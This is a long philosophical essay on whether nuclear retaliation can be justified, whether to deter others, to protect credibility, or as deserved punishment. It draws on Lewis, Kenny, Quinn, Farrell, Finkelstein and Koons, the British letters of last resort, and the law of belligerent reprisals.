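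Kenny and Kavka suggested to Lewis that behind every lesser threat was the ultimate one, to answer an all-out attack on cities with another. He agreed that such retaliation "could be nothing but vengeance" and could not possibly be right, and most of that vengeance would fall on people who had not chosen the attack. He hoped and believed that the United States did not intend to carry it out. Its war plans did include "massive attack options", but he thought that planners produce all sorts of plans that nobody means to use.

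Lewis's certainty about the salvo seems to conflict with his claim that nobody can know that only vengeance is left. The likely answer is that the president would not know the condition of his own country or of the enemy's forces, but destroying every enemy city would not help, whatever their condition. It would leave the enemy's missiles in their silos and give the enemy nothing further to lose by firing them. Lewis does allow for a tragic mistake. A president could not recognise an all-out attack as all-out, so he might reasonably order a limited counterattack to save a country that was already doomed.

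### Kenny's refusal

Kenny did not think that uncertainty could justify retaliation. He held that a country that had suffered a nuclear attack would be irrational to strike back, even from self-interest. He considered the case for a limited strike on military and economic targets the most powerful ethical defence of the deterrent, but he rejected it, partly because of how many people such a strike would kill. In Square Leg, a British government exercise that simulated a Soviet attack, no bombs fell on inner London and five hit places around its edge, such as Heathrow. Even so, an estimated 5 million people in the London area would have died within two months. Kenny inferred that a "limited" attack on the Soviet Union and its allies would probably kill tens of millions.

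He also thought surrender was a way to avoid being attacked again. He said that someone who agreed that this was the only thing to do if deterrence failed was morally at one with him, and that they could calmly discuss the risks and the expense. He could only say of someone who would fire "that he is a man with murder in his heart". He appealed to Socrates' principle that it is better to suffer wrong than to do it.

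Kenny and Lewis disagree less than this language suggests, since both reject an all-out salvo on cities and both regard surrender as a serious option. They differ over a strike on the enemy's remaining weapons. Lewis's position is stronger when those weapons are about to be fired, because more people might then die if the defender did nothing than if it struck, but Kenny's is stronger once the enemy has stopped or would stop if the defender gave in. Neither position supports destroying cities to win other countries' respect.

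### The letters in the submarines

The British government has to decide in advance how to respond to an attack that destroys it. Britain has four submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and at least one is always at sea. Each carries a *letter of last resort*, in which the prime minister tells the commanding officer what to do if an attack has killed the prime minister and any deputies and destroyed the means of sending orders. Andy Burnham had to write four of these letters when he took office on 20 July 2026, the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) reported.

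John Gower, a retired rear admiral who was the defence ministry's senior policy officer for nuclear command, describes the system in *United Kingdom* (2019). Britain is small enough for an enemy to hope that one devastating strike would prevent any reply, and the letters are meant to remove that hope. A submarine carries everything it needs to launch, and no locks require a code from outside. Before opening the letter, the captain must complete a long and complicated series of checks. One, according to the New Statesman, is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

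Press and broadcast accounts usually list four options: to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use the captain's own judgement, or to place the submarine under the command of an ally, either the United States or Australia. *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* (2026) quotes a July 2026 reply in which the Ministry of Defence said it held no information on these options.

Only the prime minister knows what is in the letters, and officials destroy unused ones unread. Gower points out that an enemy has to allow for a retaliatory order "whatever the PM has written". The wording therefore does not affect deterrence, provided the prime minister keeps it secret. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, gave up that secrecy in 2015 by saying publicly that he would not use nuclear weapons. A prime minister who keeps the wording secret needs some reason to write "retaliate"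 other than deterring the attack.

The letters also undermine one of Lewis's arguments. Lewis thought officers should obey an order to fire partly because it would come from someone who probably knew more than they did. But a prime minister writes a letter of last resort knowing nothing about the attack. The letter may be years old. The Jersey Evening Post's *‘Grim briefings’ on nuclear option await Starmer on first day as PM* notes that the old instructions stay in force until the new ones arrive, so the letter may even come from a prime minister who has just lost an election. Tony Blair saw the difficulty. As Rampen (2017) reports in *Tony Blair talks about life as “a Trot” and pressing the nuclear button*, Blair asked in a radio interview how anyone could tell what would be right in such a situation. The captain would know a little more, which favours leaving the decision to him. Handing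 the submarine to an ally has another advantage, because the ally may still have a population to defend, and the submarine's missiles could protect that population without being fired.

James Callaghan, who held office from 1976 to 1979, is the only prime minister whose decision the New Statesman found on the record. He said he would have fired if he had felt it necessary. Farley (2008), writing about the BBC radio documentary *The Human Button*, took this to include a case in which Britain had already been destroyed. Yet Callaghan also said that the weapon's value was "frankly only as a deterrent", and that if he had lived after pressing the button, "I could never, ever have forgiven myself." He did not explain what would have made firing necessary or mention teaching anyone a lesson.

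Denis Healey, defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, was among those who would have decided whether to retaliate if the prime minister, Harold Wilson, could not. He told the same programme that he would not have done so because "most of the people you'd kill would be innocent civilians", as quoted in Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*. Farley adds that Healey had to hide this during exercises to keep his job. In an interview with Anderson and Kelly (1990), in *The Lion in Winter*, he said he had stopped thinking of nuclear weapons as usable in the late 1950s, but still called them "a very powerful deterrent". These views are consistent because the Soviet government could not know what he would do.

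Forces News also says that Gordon Brown, Blair and John Major all ruled out strikes on civilian targets as futile vengeance. But in 2015 the New Statesman could not trace similar claims to an original source, and Blair's later remark suggests that he had not found the answer obvious.

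## Is it fair to punish one attacker in order to deter others?

Healey said he would not have fired, because most of the dead would have been innocent civilians. That reason would have been just as strong if firing had deterred someone. So a defender that passes the break-even test still has to ask whether it may kill innocent people to deter others.

In an easier case than a nuclear strike, an attacker acted alone and knew what he was doing, and the defender can punish him without hurting anyone else. Suppose that punishing him would also deter others. Philosophers of criminal law have long argued about whether that is a good enough reason to punish him.

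### The attacker as a scarecrow

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant held that it is always wrong to treat a person "merely as a means" to what somebody else wants. Sverdlik, in *The Permissibility of Deterrence*, explains that this seems to rule out punishing one person to frighten others, because the punishment uses the offender as a mere thing to protect other people.

Sverdlik argues that Kant's wording can't settle the matter alone. We use people as means whenever we ask a stranger the time or take a bus, and nobody minds. People can also do serious wrong without using anyone, as when someone sets off a bomb in her garden for fun, knowing that it will kill her neighbour. Borrowing from Derek Parfit, Sverdlik suggests that we treat a person *simply* as a means if we use him and think his interests have little or no moral importance. A defender that gives foreign lives a hundredth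 of the weight it gives its own comes close to this. But a defender could take the attacker's interests seriously, regret hurting him, and still make an example of him.

Bronsther (2018), in *Two Theories of Deterrent Punishment*, objects that we must not sacrifice people to reduce threats for which they are not responsible. This objection also applies to a defender who retaliates to deter other states. The attacker is responsible for his own attack, but it is much less clear that he is responsible for what some other state might do next year.

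### Quinn's argument from the right to threaten

Quinn (1985), in *Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish*, derived the right to punish from the right to threaten. People usually assume the reverse, that we may threaten a punishment because we would be entitled to inflict it. Quinn argued that everyone's right to self-protection gives them a right to threaten those who might attack them, and that if the threat did not violate the attacker's rights, carrying it out does not violate them either.

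Quinn restated the claim more carefully in his *Reply to Brook* (1994): if someone has no good moral objection to a sincere threat against him, he has, other things being equal, no good moral objection to our carrying it out. A good objection here means a right to be free from the treatment, so the claim is only about what the attacker can complain of. A defender might have no good reason to retaliate even if doing so would violate nobody's rights.

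To support the step from threatening to punishing, Quinn imagined a machine that would identify attackers and punish them with no further human decision. Installing the machine harms nobody and makes innocent people safer. The machine hurts only those who attack despite the warning, which they had no right to do. Quinn thought that if we may install the machine, we may also threaten people and then punish them ourselves.

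Quinn's theory would answer Kant, because the attacker suffers only what the defender threatened in order to deter *him*. Quinn did not think we could punish someone solely because it would deter others. So although his theory implies that the attacker can't complain about retaliation, the reason has nothing to do with what observers would learn from it, which is what matters to a defender worried about its reputation.

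The weak point is the comparison between punishing by hand and installing a machine that punishes automatically. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, points out that someone who installs the machine makes a single choice, before any attack, while there is still something to deter. Someone who punishes by hand makes another choice after deterrence has failed, and she says the comparison assumes away the problem of justifying it. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, adds that whoever installs the machine merely foresees the harm, while whoever punishes intends it. These objections seem right, and they are especially damaging for a failed threat, where only the later choice is left, even for a submarine captain, who has to decide whether to obey a letter of last resort.

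### Making the attacker bear the cost

Farrell (1990), in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, starts instead from a principle about cases where somebody has to suffer harm. If a person knowingly and wrongly forces someone else to choose between harming him and being harmed herself, she may harm him, provided the two harms are roughly proportional. This principle, which Farrell took from Phillip Montague, explains ordinary self-defence, and Farrell thinks it explains some retaliation as well.

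Suppose someone attacks me in a place with no police, and I do nothing. A bystander who would never have dared to attack me before now thinks he could get away with it. My attacker has made other people more likely to attack me, and he has forced me to either hurt him or live with the extra danger. Farrell assumes that a higher chance of being wrongly harmed is itself a harm. On that assumption, I may make the attacker bear the burden of restoring my security.

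The principle covers only as much retaliation as it takes to remove the danger the attacker added. Suppose the chance of a later attack was 18 per cent before the neighbour struck, and will be 30 per cent if the defender doesn't retaliate. Retaliation that brought the chance back to 18 per cent would remove the danger the neighbour added. Harsher retaliation might bring it down to 15 per cent, but the principle does not cover the extra harshness, because the neighbour isn't responsible for the danger that existed before he attacked.

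The dispute about how observers judge resolve matters morally as well as strategically. If Mercer is right that enemies rarely conclude that a defender is weak, holding back would not raise the danger, though retaliating might still lower it. Farrell accepts that the principle would not permit retaliation in that case, because it allows a defender to harm the attacker to avoid the danger of looking weak, but not to gain the advantage of looking strong.

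Bronsther gives a similar argument for criminal punishment. He compares offenders to factories whose pollution adds to a common smog, because each offender makes the law a little less reliable for everybody. On this view, using an offender to deter others forces him to repair damage he helped to cause.

### Alone on an island

Farrell thinks that being justified in making a threat is not enough to justify carrying it out, although the inference is tempting. He supports his view with a case.

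Two men live alone on a desert island. One has good reason to think the other will try to kill him, and can prevent it only by threatening to kill the other man if he tries. The other man tries anyway and fails. He then has a complete change of heart, and the defender gets conclusive evidence that his attacker neither would nor could ever attack anyone again.

Making the threat was justified because it was an attempt to save an innocent life. Killing the man now would protect nobody, since there are no observers and the only possible future attacker has become harmless. Farrell concludes that the defender can't justify killing him except by appealing to what the man deserves, which is a separate argument. If the defender had installed a retaliation machine instead, the man would be dead, but installing it might still have been the right decision.

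Quinn could reply that the man has no *right* to be spared, because he knew of a legitimate threat when he attacked. But it is hard to believe that a repentant and harmless man has no complaint against someone who kills him for nothing. Even if he has none, that person still needs a reason to kill him.

### "You staked your own credibility"

Farrell then changes the case so that the man remains dangerous. Suppose the principle about unavoidable harm would allow the defender to imprison him for six months. The defender had threatened two years, roughly what it would take to prevent a second attack, and two years is still proportionate to the offence. Farrell thinks most people would let the defender impose the two years because he had warned the man.

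The obvious reason to think the punishment is fair is that the attacker knew about the threat, attacked anyway, and so forced the defender to choose between enforcing it and losing credibility. But the attacker can reasonably reply that the defender's credibility is at stake only because the defender chose to make a threat.

The attacker could make the same reply about the president's public oath, which raised the chance of a later attack from 30 to 40 per cent if the president showed restraint. The attacker could accept responsibility for the rise from 18 to 30 per cent but say that the president caused the other 10 points.

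Farrell replies that if a decent person could make threats but never enforce them, everyone would learn that her threats were empty the first time someone ignored one. So she must either make threats and enforce them when necessary or give up this form of protection. The first course moves some of the risk from innocent people to those who would wrong them, who can avoid it by leaving her alone. He thinks she is entitled to choose the first course. His final principle is that a defender may enforce a justified threat if failing to do so would damage her credibility and make her more vulnerable, as long as the penalty stays within certain limits and falls only on offenders.

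This doesn't bring back the principle he rejected, since on the island the defender has no credibility left to protect. It also explains why the warning matters. But it answers the attacker's rejoinder better for some threats than for others. A burglar who breaks a shopkeeper's lock can't refuse to pay for it because the shopkeeper chose to fit one, but he might fairly dispute the bill if the lock were solid gold. A threat that the defender needed to make, and that went no further than necessary, is like the ordinary lock. The president's oath is like the gold one if a quiet warning would have deterred the neighbour just as well.

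Farrell also compares enforcing threats only with not enforcing them, although a defender usually has other ways to make itself safer. Elzein (2021), in *Deterrence and Self-Defence*, thinks these alternatives are the real difficulty with deterrent punishment. She accepts that self-defence may outweigh Kant's objection, but only if the harm is a last resort. She imagines a woman who works at the bottom of a well, below a windy mountain path from which people keep falling. The woman could put up a fence or a net, but instead she disintegrates dozens of people every day with a ray gun before they can crush her. Elzein doesn't think the woman ever quite loses the right to defend herself, but her neglect becomes an increasingly serious wrong. A defender is in a similar position if it could prevent the next attack by strengthening its air defences but instead punishes the last attacker to deter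 others.

### Punishing for other people's protection

Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, argues that Quinn conceded too much to Kant, because the right of self-protection on which Quinn relied can justify punishing one person as a means of deterring others. Otsuka also argues that third parties, including state officials, may do this to uphold the victims' right to protection. If he is right, reputation can be a legitimate reason to retaliate as well as a prudent one, and a defender's allies could act on it too.

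Victor Tadros gives a different reason why we may sometimes use wrongdoers to deter others, based on the wrongdoers' duties. *Innocence Lost* summarises this kind of view: we may use a person's suffering for a good purpose if he has an enforceable duty to undergo it. *Rethinking The Ends of Harm* objects that an offender owes this duty to his victim, so a state that takes it over for the public benefit uses the victim. The objection is weaker between states because the retaliating state is usually the one that was attacked, although its dead citizens might not have wanted retaliation in their name.

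Finkelstein is more suspicious of making examples of people. Her main case is a police officer who shouts a warning at a fleeing suspect and then shoots. Shooting the suspect might teach later suspects to stop, but she thinks a liberal state has to justify violence to each person individually, and that frightening others doesn't justify shooting this one.

Finkelstein looks for the justification in the plan of making a threat and, if necessary, carrying it out. She follows Gauthier's view that it can be rational to keep an assurance at a loss because giving and keeping it was the best plan available. She proposes weighing how much the threat improved the chance of deterrence against the *full* loss from carrying it out. Before making a threat, one would normally discount that loss by the chance of never incurring it. Finkelstein rejects the discount because someone deciding whether to carry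 out a failed threat faces the whole loss.

In her own example, Abigail threatens to reveal Burt's affair if he applies for a job that she wants. Deterring him is worth $1,000 to her, and carrying out the threat would cost her $300. The threat lowers the chance that he applies from 80 to 60 per cent. The other row applies her test to the defender from the earlier example, on the assumption that the threat lowered the chance of the original attack from 50 to 5 per cent. It gives full weight to the people in the cities, so the strike counts as a loss of 510.

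| Threat | Benefit of making it | Cost discounted in advance | Full cost after it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abigail's | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 | 0.6 × 300 = 180 | 300 |
| Destroying cities | 0.45 × 100 = 45 | 0.05 × 510 = 25.5 | 510 |

Both threats look worthwhile in advance, but both fail Finkelstein's test. She says the test would explain why many people think credible threats of nuclear retaliation are irrational. No threat to answer an attack with equal harm could pass the test if everybody's losses count the same. The threat's benefit would equal the harm of carrying it out only if it made an otherwise certain attack impossible, and then the threat would never fail.

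The test is stricter about severe penalties than Farrell's principle, but looser about pointless ones. It could allow the defender on the island to imprison the repentant man for two years, because the threat had once offered a good chance of saving a life. Finkelstein compares that chance to a lottery ticket, which may be a benefit even if it doesn't win. Even if the chance was a benefit, it seems a poor reason to lock up a harmless man after the threat has failed. She is tentative about the moral version of her theory, and ends by wondering whether mutual advantage is enough to justify violence that nothing else justifies.

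### What this means for a strike on cities

These theories give a defender little justification for burning a city. Farrell would allow it to inflict only as much harm as it would be allowed to inflict in directly defending itself against the same kind of offence. In the example, the defender lost 100 units in the attack and the strike would do 500 units of harm to the people in the cities, which is hard to call proportionate. An equally heavy reply to a much heavier attack might be proportionate, but it would still have to protect someone, and it could not restore the security of a defender that no longer exists.

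The more basic problem is that most people in the target cities attacked nobody. David Boonin once objected that self-defence theories of punishment would let a state punish criminals' children if harming each child saved five other innocent people by frightening potential criminals. Residents of the target cities are in the same position as those children. Cogley answers Boonin that the self-defence principle permits shifting harm onto the person whose wrongdoing made it unavoidable, but not from some innocent people onto others just because fewer would be harmed. Farrell says in a footnote that harming innocent people to deter someone else might conceivably be justified, but not by his principles.

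Quinn's theory even seems to imply that the defender wronged the residents by sincerely threatening to burn them, before anyone attacked. He held that the connection between threatening and punishing runs both ways, so if someone has a good objection to our carrying out a threat against him, then, other things being equal, he had a good objection to the threat. The residents clearly have a good objection to being burned. Kavka thought it could be right to intend the strike even though carrying it out would be wrong, so he would have to say that other things are not equal when the threat is the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

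A defender might answer that its enemy is a state, which is guilty as a whole. *The Justice of Punitive Wars* (2026) argues that punishment can be a just cause for war, drawing on Christian List and Philip Pettit's work on groups. Luban (2011), in *War as Punishment*, had already objected that the injured party is a biased judge and that war punishes the wrong people collectively. Even if a state can be guilty as a group, its guilt does not pass to every child who lives there, just as a court that can fine a guilty company can't imprison its cleaners.

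These arguments leave more room for retaliation against the leaders who ordered the attack or the forces that carried it out. Such a strike would probably kill some civilians. The defender could appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which can permit causing deaths that are foreseen but not intended if the good at stake is great enough. Elzein notes that this distinction is controversial and depends on how we describe the aim. But a defender who strikes cities to impress other governments clearly intends the destruction, because it is the means of impressing them.

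The defender could say that fairness matters less when enough lives are at stake. Elzein mentions that people seem more willing to accept pushing a bystander into a suicide bomber when nothing else would save a crowded bus. But in that case the bomb is about to go off. A defender that destroys a city to protect its reputation kills people now to change the odds of a later attack by an amount it can only guess.

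## Can an attacker's desert justify retaliation?

Farrell thought the only remaining argument for killing the repentant man on the island was that he deserved it. That argument doesn't depend on observers or future attacks, so if it justifies retaliation at all, it does so even for a defender with nothing left to protect.

The idea that an attacker's desert can justify retaliation comes from *retributivism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) sets out three principles: people who commit serious wrongs deserve a proportionate punishment; it is good in itself for a legitimate punisher to give it to them; and nobody may intentionally punish the innocent, or punish the guilty more than they deserve.

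The encyclopedia illustrates this with a judge who must sentence a rapist who, because of illness, can no longer attack anyone. The judge could send him to live comfortably on a tropical island, as long as he regularly lets the authorities film him in prison clothes. The public would think he was serving hard time, so the films would deter other people. Many people feel that the judge would still have some reason to punish him more harshly.

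A defender could in principle face the same choice. Suppose it could fake its retaliation so well that every government believed it had killed the leaders who ordered the attack. Its reputation would be safe, so if it still had a reason to kill them, that reason would be that they deserved to die.

### Kant's last murderer

Kant gave the most famous example of punishment with no future benefit. He imagined the people of an island agreeing to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. Before they left, he wrote, they would have to execute the last murderer in their prison, so that the murderer got what his deeds deserved. Otherwise "bloodguilt" would cling to them as collaborators in injustice.

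Executing the murderer would not protect the society, which is about to disperse, and Kant doesn't argue that it would make anyone else safer. A submarine crew whose country no longer exists is in a similar position. Reputation gives the crew no reason to fire, but Kant's example might seem to give them one. If a people about to disperse must punish its last murderer, perhaps the survivors of a people that has just been killed must punish the killers.

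But unlike the islanders with their murderer, the crew does not have the attackers in prison, has no legal authority over them, and cannot kill them without killing other people. Kant himself did not think that one state could punish another. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that a punitive war between states is inconceivable because neither is the other's master, and no court stands above both to decide which was unjust. He also wanted an absolute ban on wars of extermination, because such wars would bring perpetual peace only in "the vast burial ground of the human race".

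Thomason, in *The Symbol of Justice*, examines other passages in which Kant mentions bloodguilt, some of them darker than the island example. In one, if the criminal escapes punishment, his descendants must suffer for the crime, or an innocent person may have to atone for it. Thomason argues that Kant was describing how people think about justice, not recommending that anyone punish the innocent. If so, a defender can take the passages as a warning that the feeling that somebody must be punished can be so strong that people stop caring whether they have the right person.

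### A duty, a reason or a permission

Most retributivists today make a weaker claim than Kant's. They think desert gives a reason to punish, but other considerations can outweigh it. For example, most would let one guilty person off lightly if that made it possible to punish two others who were equally guilty. *Negative retributivism* is weaker still. It holds that wrongdoers lose their right not to be punished, but that any reason to punish them must come from some further good, such as deterrence.

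Suppose a defender with no future has captured a guilty leader and can punish him without harming anyone else.

| View | What his desert does | What the defender should do |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's, if it applied between states | Creates a duty to punish him | Punish him |
| Positive retributivism | Gives a reason to punish him | Punish him, unless the cost is too high |
| Negative retributivism | Takes away his right not to be punished | Leave him alone, if punishing him would do no good |

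Negative retributivism can't justify carrying out a threat that fails the break-even test, because it counts only deterrence and similar benefits as positive reasons to punish. Positive retributivism can, because it also counts desert, but only if desert is a strong enough reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it implausible that desert alone could justify the burdens of a criminal justice system, which include wrongful convictions and harm to prisoners' families. Preventing crime has to justify most of them. If that is right, desert is far too weak a reason to destroy a city.

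Retributivists also have to explain why wrongdoers deserve to suffer when a community could condemn them instead. The philosopher Jean Hampton argued that a wrongdoer treats his victim as an inferior, and that punishment corrects this by defeating the wrongdoer. The survivors of a destroyed country might well agree, since doing nothing could seem to concede that their dead did not matter. Critics reply that public condemnation and compensation could reaffirm the victim's worth without further suffering. A defender that burns a city to affirm the worth of its own people also treats the city's residents as if they did not matter.

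### How retribution differs from revenge

The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished retribution from revenge. Revenge is personal, and the avenger enjoys the other person's suffering. Anyone with the proper authority could carry out retribution, and they may feel nothing, or be pleased only that justice is done. A wrongdoer could therefore deserve punishment even if nobody wanted revenge on him.

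A captain could test his motives by asking whether he would also fire on behalf of a distant country that the same enemy had destroyed in the same way. If he would fire only for his own country, he probably wants revenge. He could also ask how he would feel if a court had already convicted the enemy's leaders and punished them as they deserved, since a retributivist would then see no need for further punishment.

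A vengeful person can still inflict only what the offender deserves, so a vengeful motive does not make a punishment unjust. But it is a good reason to distrust the person who sets the sentence. Pomona College's *Luban on war as punishment* (2014) quotes Luban as provisionally accepting retributivism but still rejecting punishment through war. He worries about biased judges partly because they are likely to take vengeance, which is not limited to proportionate punishment.

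### The people in the cities

Lewis called nuclear retaliation against the Soviet Union "off-target vengeance" if it would achieve nothing else. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, he argued that little of it would fall on the leaders who chose to attack or on their loyal followers. Most would fall on people who obeyed the Soviet government out of fear and did not accept that it acted for them. He called these people the enemy's slaves, victims of the same government that had attacked the United States, and thought this was as true in Moscow as in Warsaw or Prague.

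Retributivism forbids intentionally punishing people who have done no wrong, so anyone who takes desert seriously has a strong reason not to destroy cities where such people live.

Lewis then wrote that citizens of a popular democracy mostly support their system of government and accept some responsibility for what it does, whether or not they caused it. Vengeance against them would therefore be on target, he said, and added: "Mostly. But of course there are still the infants." This suggested that, in this one way, Soviet officers ready to destroy American cities might be in a better moral position than American officers ready to destroy Soviet ones. Lewis found this distressing, but he thought American officers escaped the comparison because they did not really intend useless vengeance.

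The remark is too hasty even about democracies. Suppose a city has a million people, 200,000 of them children, and 560,000 of the adults voted at the last election, 290,000 of them for the governing party. A strike that killed everyone in the city would kill 710,000 people who were too young to vote, stayed at home or voted for somebody else. Many of the other 290,000 may have been voting about taxes or hospitals, and the government probably didn't consult them before launching its missiles. Some may have cheered the attack and deserve blame for it, but that doesn't mean they deserve to burn to death.

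### Can a whole state be guilty?

In *The Justice of Punitive Wars*, Koons tries to show how a state can be guilty even if its citizens are not. He imagines a country called Freedonia in which three officials each represent an ethnic group. They decide one question at a time by majority vote, and the executive has to carry out the result without further inquiry. Some settlers from a neighbouring country, Sylvania, are accused of flying their own flag.

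| Question | Blue's official | Violet's official | Green's official | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did they fly the flag? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is that treason? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Should traitors die? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Should these settlers die? | No | No | No | No vote held |

In the example Koons uses, Freedonia executes the settlers, although every official thought they should live. Koons argues that no individual is responsible for the killing, so Freedonia must be. The example relies on List and Pettit's proof that a group cannot always keep its views consistent if it forms its view on each question only by combining its members' views on that question.

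One might object that the officials did wrong by taking part in such a dangerous procedure. Koons answers that the settlers suffered something worse than exposure to a risk, and that the officials' guilt does not account for all of it. It is less clear that anyone must be guilty of the rest. A badly designed procedure, like a badly designed bridge, can kill people without anybody being guilty of murder. The example also fits a nuclear attack poorly, because a few identifiable people usually decide to launch one. Koons accepts that real cases nearly always involve guilty individuals, but thinks the group can be guilty as well.

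Even if he is right about that, it must also be possible to punish the state without punishing its innocent citizens. Koons says it is, just as we can punish a man without punishing his arm, even if his arm gets hurt. If a baseball league takes a championship away from a team that cheated, the players lose only something they had as members of the team. Similarly, the victors in a war could fine the losing state's treasury or seize its public property. Koons suggests that the Allies could have dissolved Germany after the First World War and divided its public assets among new states without necessarily leaving any German worse off.

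But people do not owe their lives to their citizenship the way players owe a championship to their team, so killing them takes away far more than a benefit of membership. Koons defends going to war to impose punitive peace terms afterwards, ideally through an international organisation, and says he is not defending the destruction of war as a punishment. His argument could support making the attacker's state pay reparations, but not destroying its cities.

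### Judge, sentence and evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) explains that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the question of why we should punish at all from the questions of whom to punish and how much. Even a defender that could harm only the guilty would need the authority to punish them, a way to decide how severe the punishment should be, and proof of what they did.

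A defending state's best claim to the authority to punish comes from Thomas Hobbes and John Locke, who held that victims may punish wrongdoers where there is no government to do it. States have no government above them, so a state that has been attacked might claim this right. Luban objects that victims would be biased judges. Koons replies that a victim can be impartial in principle, though he thinks it would be extremely difficult in practice. The defender would also have no established procedure to guard against abuse. McMahan, in *Aggression and Punishment*, quotes Michael Walzer's observation that international law has never firmly settled the procedures or forms of punishment by war.

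The ancient rule of an eye for an eye limits what an offender should suffer for what he himself did. It does not justify destroying a city in return for a city, although it may seem to. A leader who has killed ten million people can die only once, so if the defender insists on ten million deaths in return, nearly all of the dead will have to be other people.

Retributivists accept that any system of punishment will sometimes punish the innocent by mistake. They think punishers can still act permissibly if they meet the right standard of proof, which in criminal courts is usually proof beyond reasonable doubt. A submarine captain whose main evidence is that the radio has gone silent falls far short of that standard. He may not know which country attacked, or whether its government ordered the attack.

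The leader's desert also gives the captain no reason to hurry. A leader who deserves punishment tonight will still deserve it after a trial in five years, whereas a strike meant to stop the next missile has to come before that missile. The captain might fear that no trial will ever take place, and a retributivist would count the leader's escape as a real loss. But letting a guilty person off is usually a less serious failure than punishing an innocent one.

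### Striking only the leaders or the attacking forces

A defender could avoid most of these objections to destroying cities by aiming at the bunker where the leaders gave the order, or at the bases that launched the missiles. Such targeting is more practical now than when Lewis wrote. Sagan and Weiner (2021), in *The Rule of Law and the Role of Strategy in U.S. Nuclear Doctrine*, compare two American weapons. The Polaris A-1 missile of 1960 carried a 600-kiloton warhead and would have missed its target by more than 1.1 miles half the time. The B61-12 bomb should land within 100 feet of its target at least half the time, and it reportedly has a setting with only 2 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

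Better aim does not help the defender identify who is guilty. Some ministers may have opposed the attack. The crews who launched the missiles, like the civilians Lewis had in mind, may have obeyed because they feared what would happen to them if they refused. Sagan and Weiner say that the law of war allows attacks on officials in the military chain of command or directly taking part in the fighting, but not on a country's whole political leadership or ruling party.

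Retaliation would also kill some bystanders. *Who Does War Punish?* (Appel, 2013) quotes Luban's view that even the most discriminating war "breaks whatever it touches" and is therefore a collective punishment. That may go too far, since a judge who sends a father to prison knows that his children will suffer but is not punishing them. Retributivists do not count such side effects as punishment, but they still have to justify them.

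If the strike would stop another attack, the lives it saved might justify the bystanders' deaths. But giving fifty guilty people what they deserve does not seem a good enough reason to kill several thousand of their neighbours, especially if a court might be able to try the fifty later. A precise strike on the guilty can therefore be wrong even if it punishes no innocent people, because the retribution does not justify killing so many bystanders.

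The defender's stated aim must also be its real one. Sagan and Weiner point out that attacking a military target is illegal if the real aim is to cause the supposedly incidental harm to civilians. A defender that chooses a bunker because it lies under a city is still attacking the city.

### Lewis's defence of vengefulness

Lewis condemned useless nuclear vengeance, but he would not despise people just for wanting it. He asked what we should think of missile crews who sincerely intended to retaliate even if it could do no good. Their intention might have protected their country in the best way possible, but they would also be ready to commit an enormous massacre for nothing.

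Lewis thought vengefulness was part of a "package deal" with love of one's country. He doubted that anyone could really love a country without being inclined to treat its enemies as personal enemies, or could really regard people as enemies without wishing to harm them. He thought this was true of people anything like us, even if it was not true by definition. He could not bring himself to reproach an Afghan patriot who wanted to avenge his countrymen, and he saw no reason to judge Americans differently. A person moved only by impartial goodwill towards everyone struck him as repellent.

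Grief and loyalty often make people want to hurt whoever killed their friends. But loyal people can satisfy much of that wish by defeating the enemy or putting its leaders on trial. Besides, Lewis's claim is about character, and he did not think it excused retaliation. He held that we can admire a person's loyalty and condemn what he is ready to do, and that we don't need a single verdict on him as a whole. Loyalty also does not require revenge on the wrong people, since a patriot who makes his country's enemies his own has no quarrel with those enemies' victims.

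### Reprisals in the law of war

The law of war has traditionally allowed some *belligerent reprisals*, which are normally illegal acts that one side in a war commits to make the other side stop breaking the law. This justification does not depend on anyone deserving to suffer. In July 1863, during the American Civil War, President Lincoln ordered the Union to execute a Confederate soldier for every Union soldier whom the enemy killed in violation of the laws of war. For every captured soldier whom the enemy enslaved, the Union would put a Confederate prisoner to hard labour until the enslaved man was free. The prisoners did not have to be guilty of anything, because their suffering was meant to change what their government did.

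The Lieber Code, which the Union issued to its armies that year, prohibited retaliation as "a measure of mere revenge" and allowed it only as a means of protection, after careful inquiry into what the enemy had done. Ford (2021), in *Are Belligerent Reprisals against Civilians Legal?*, lists the main conditions in the modern doctrine. A state must announce that its act is a reprisal, keep it proportionate, spare anyone whom a treaty specifically protects, and stop once the enemy stops its violations.

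These conditions rule out most of the retaliation that the argument from desert would support. If the enemy has fired all its missiles and the war is over, there is no violation left to stop, so a submarine crew that destroys the attacker's cities after its own country has been destroyed is not enforcing the law. Impressing other governments would not count as a legal purpose either, because a reprisal must aim to change the conduct of the state that broke the law.

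A limited nuclear attack in a continuing war is a harder case. If the enemy has destroyed a city and may destroy another, a threat to destroy one of its cities in return could be an attempt to enforce the laws of war. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 banned reprisals against prisoners of war, the wounded, and civilians in enemy hands. A 1977 addition, Protocol I, banned reprisal attacks on all civilians, but the United States never ratified it. In 1987 Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, said that giving up the option of reprisal would remove "a significant deterrent" that protected civilians on all sides. Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, but reserved the right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures the protocol forbids, for the sole purpose of making the enemy stop.

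The United States could still be bound by customary law, which develops when states generally follow a rule and believe that the law requires it. Sagan and Weiner argue in Just Security that the ban has become such a rule. Their best evidence is how other states react to violations. When Iran and Iraq bombed each other's cities in the 1980s and claimed a right of reprisal, the UN Security Council condemned the attacks. They know of no similar claim since then that escaped harsh criticism. Sagan and Weiner also deny that the United States is exempt as a "persistent objector", a state that openly opposed a rule while it was forming. The last clear American objection they found was in 1995.

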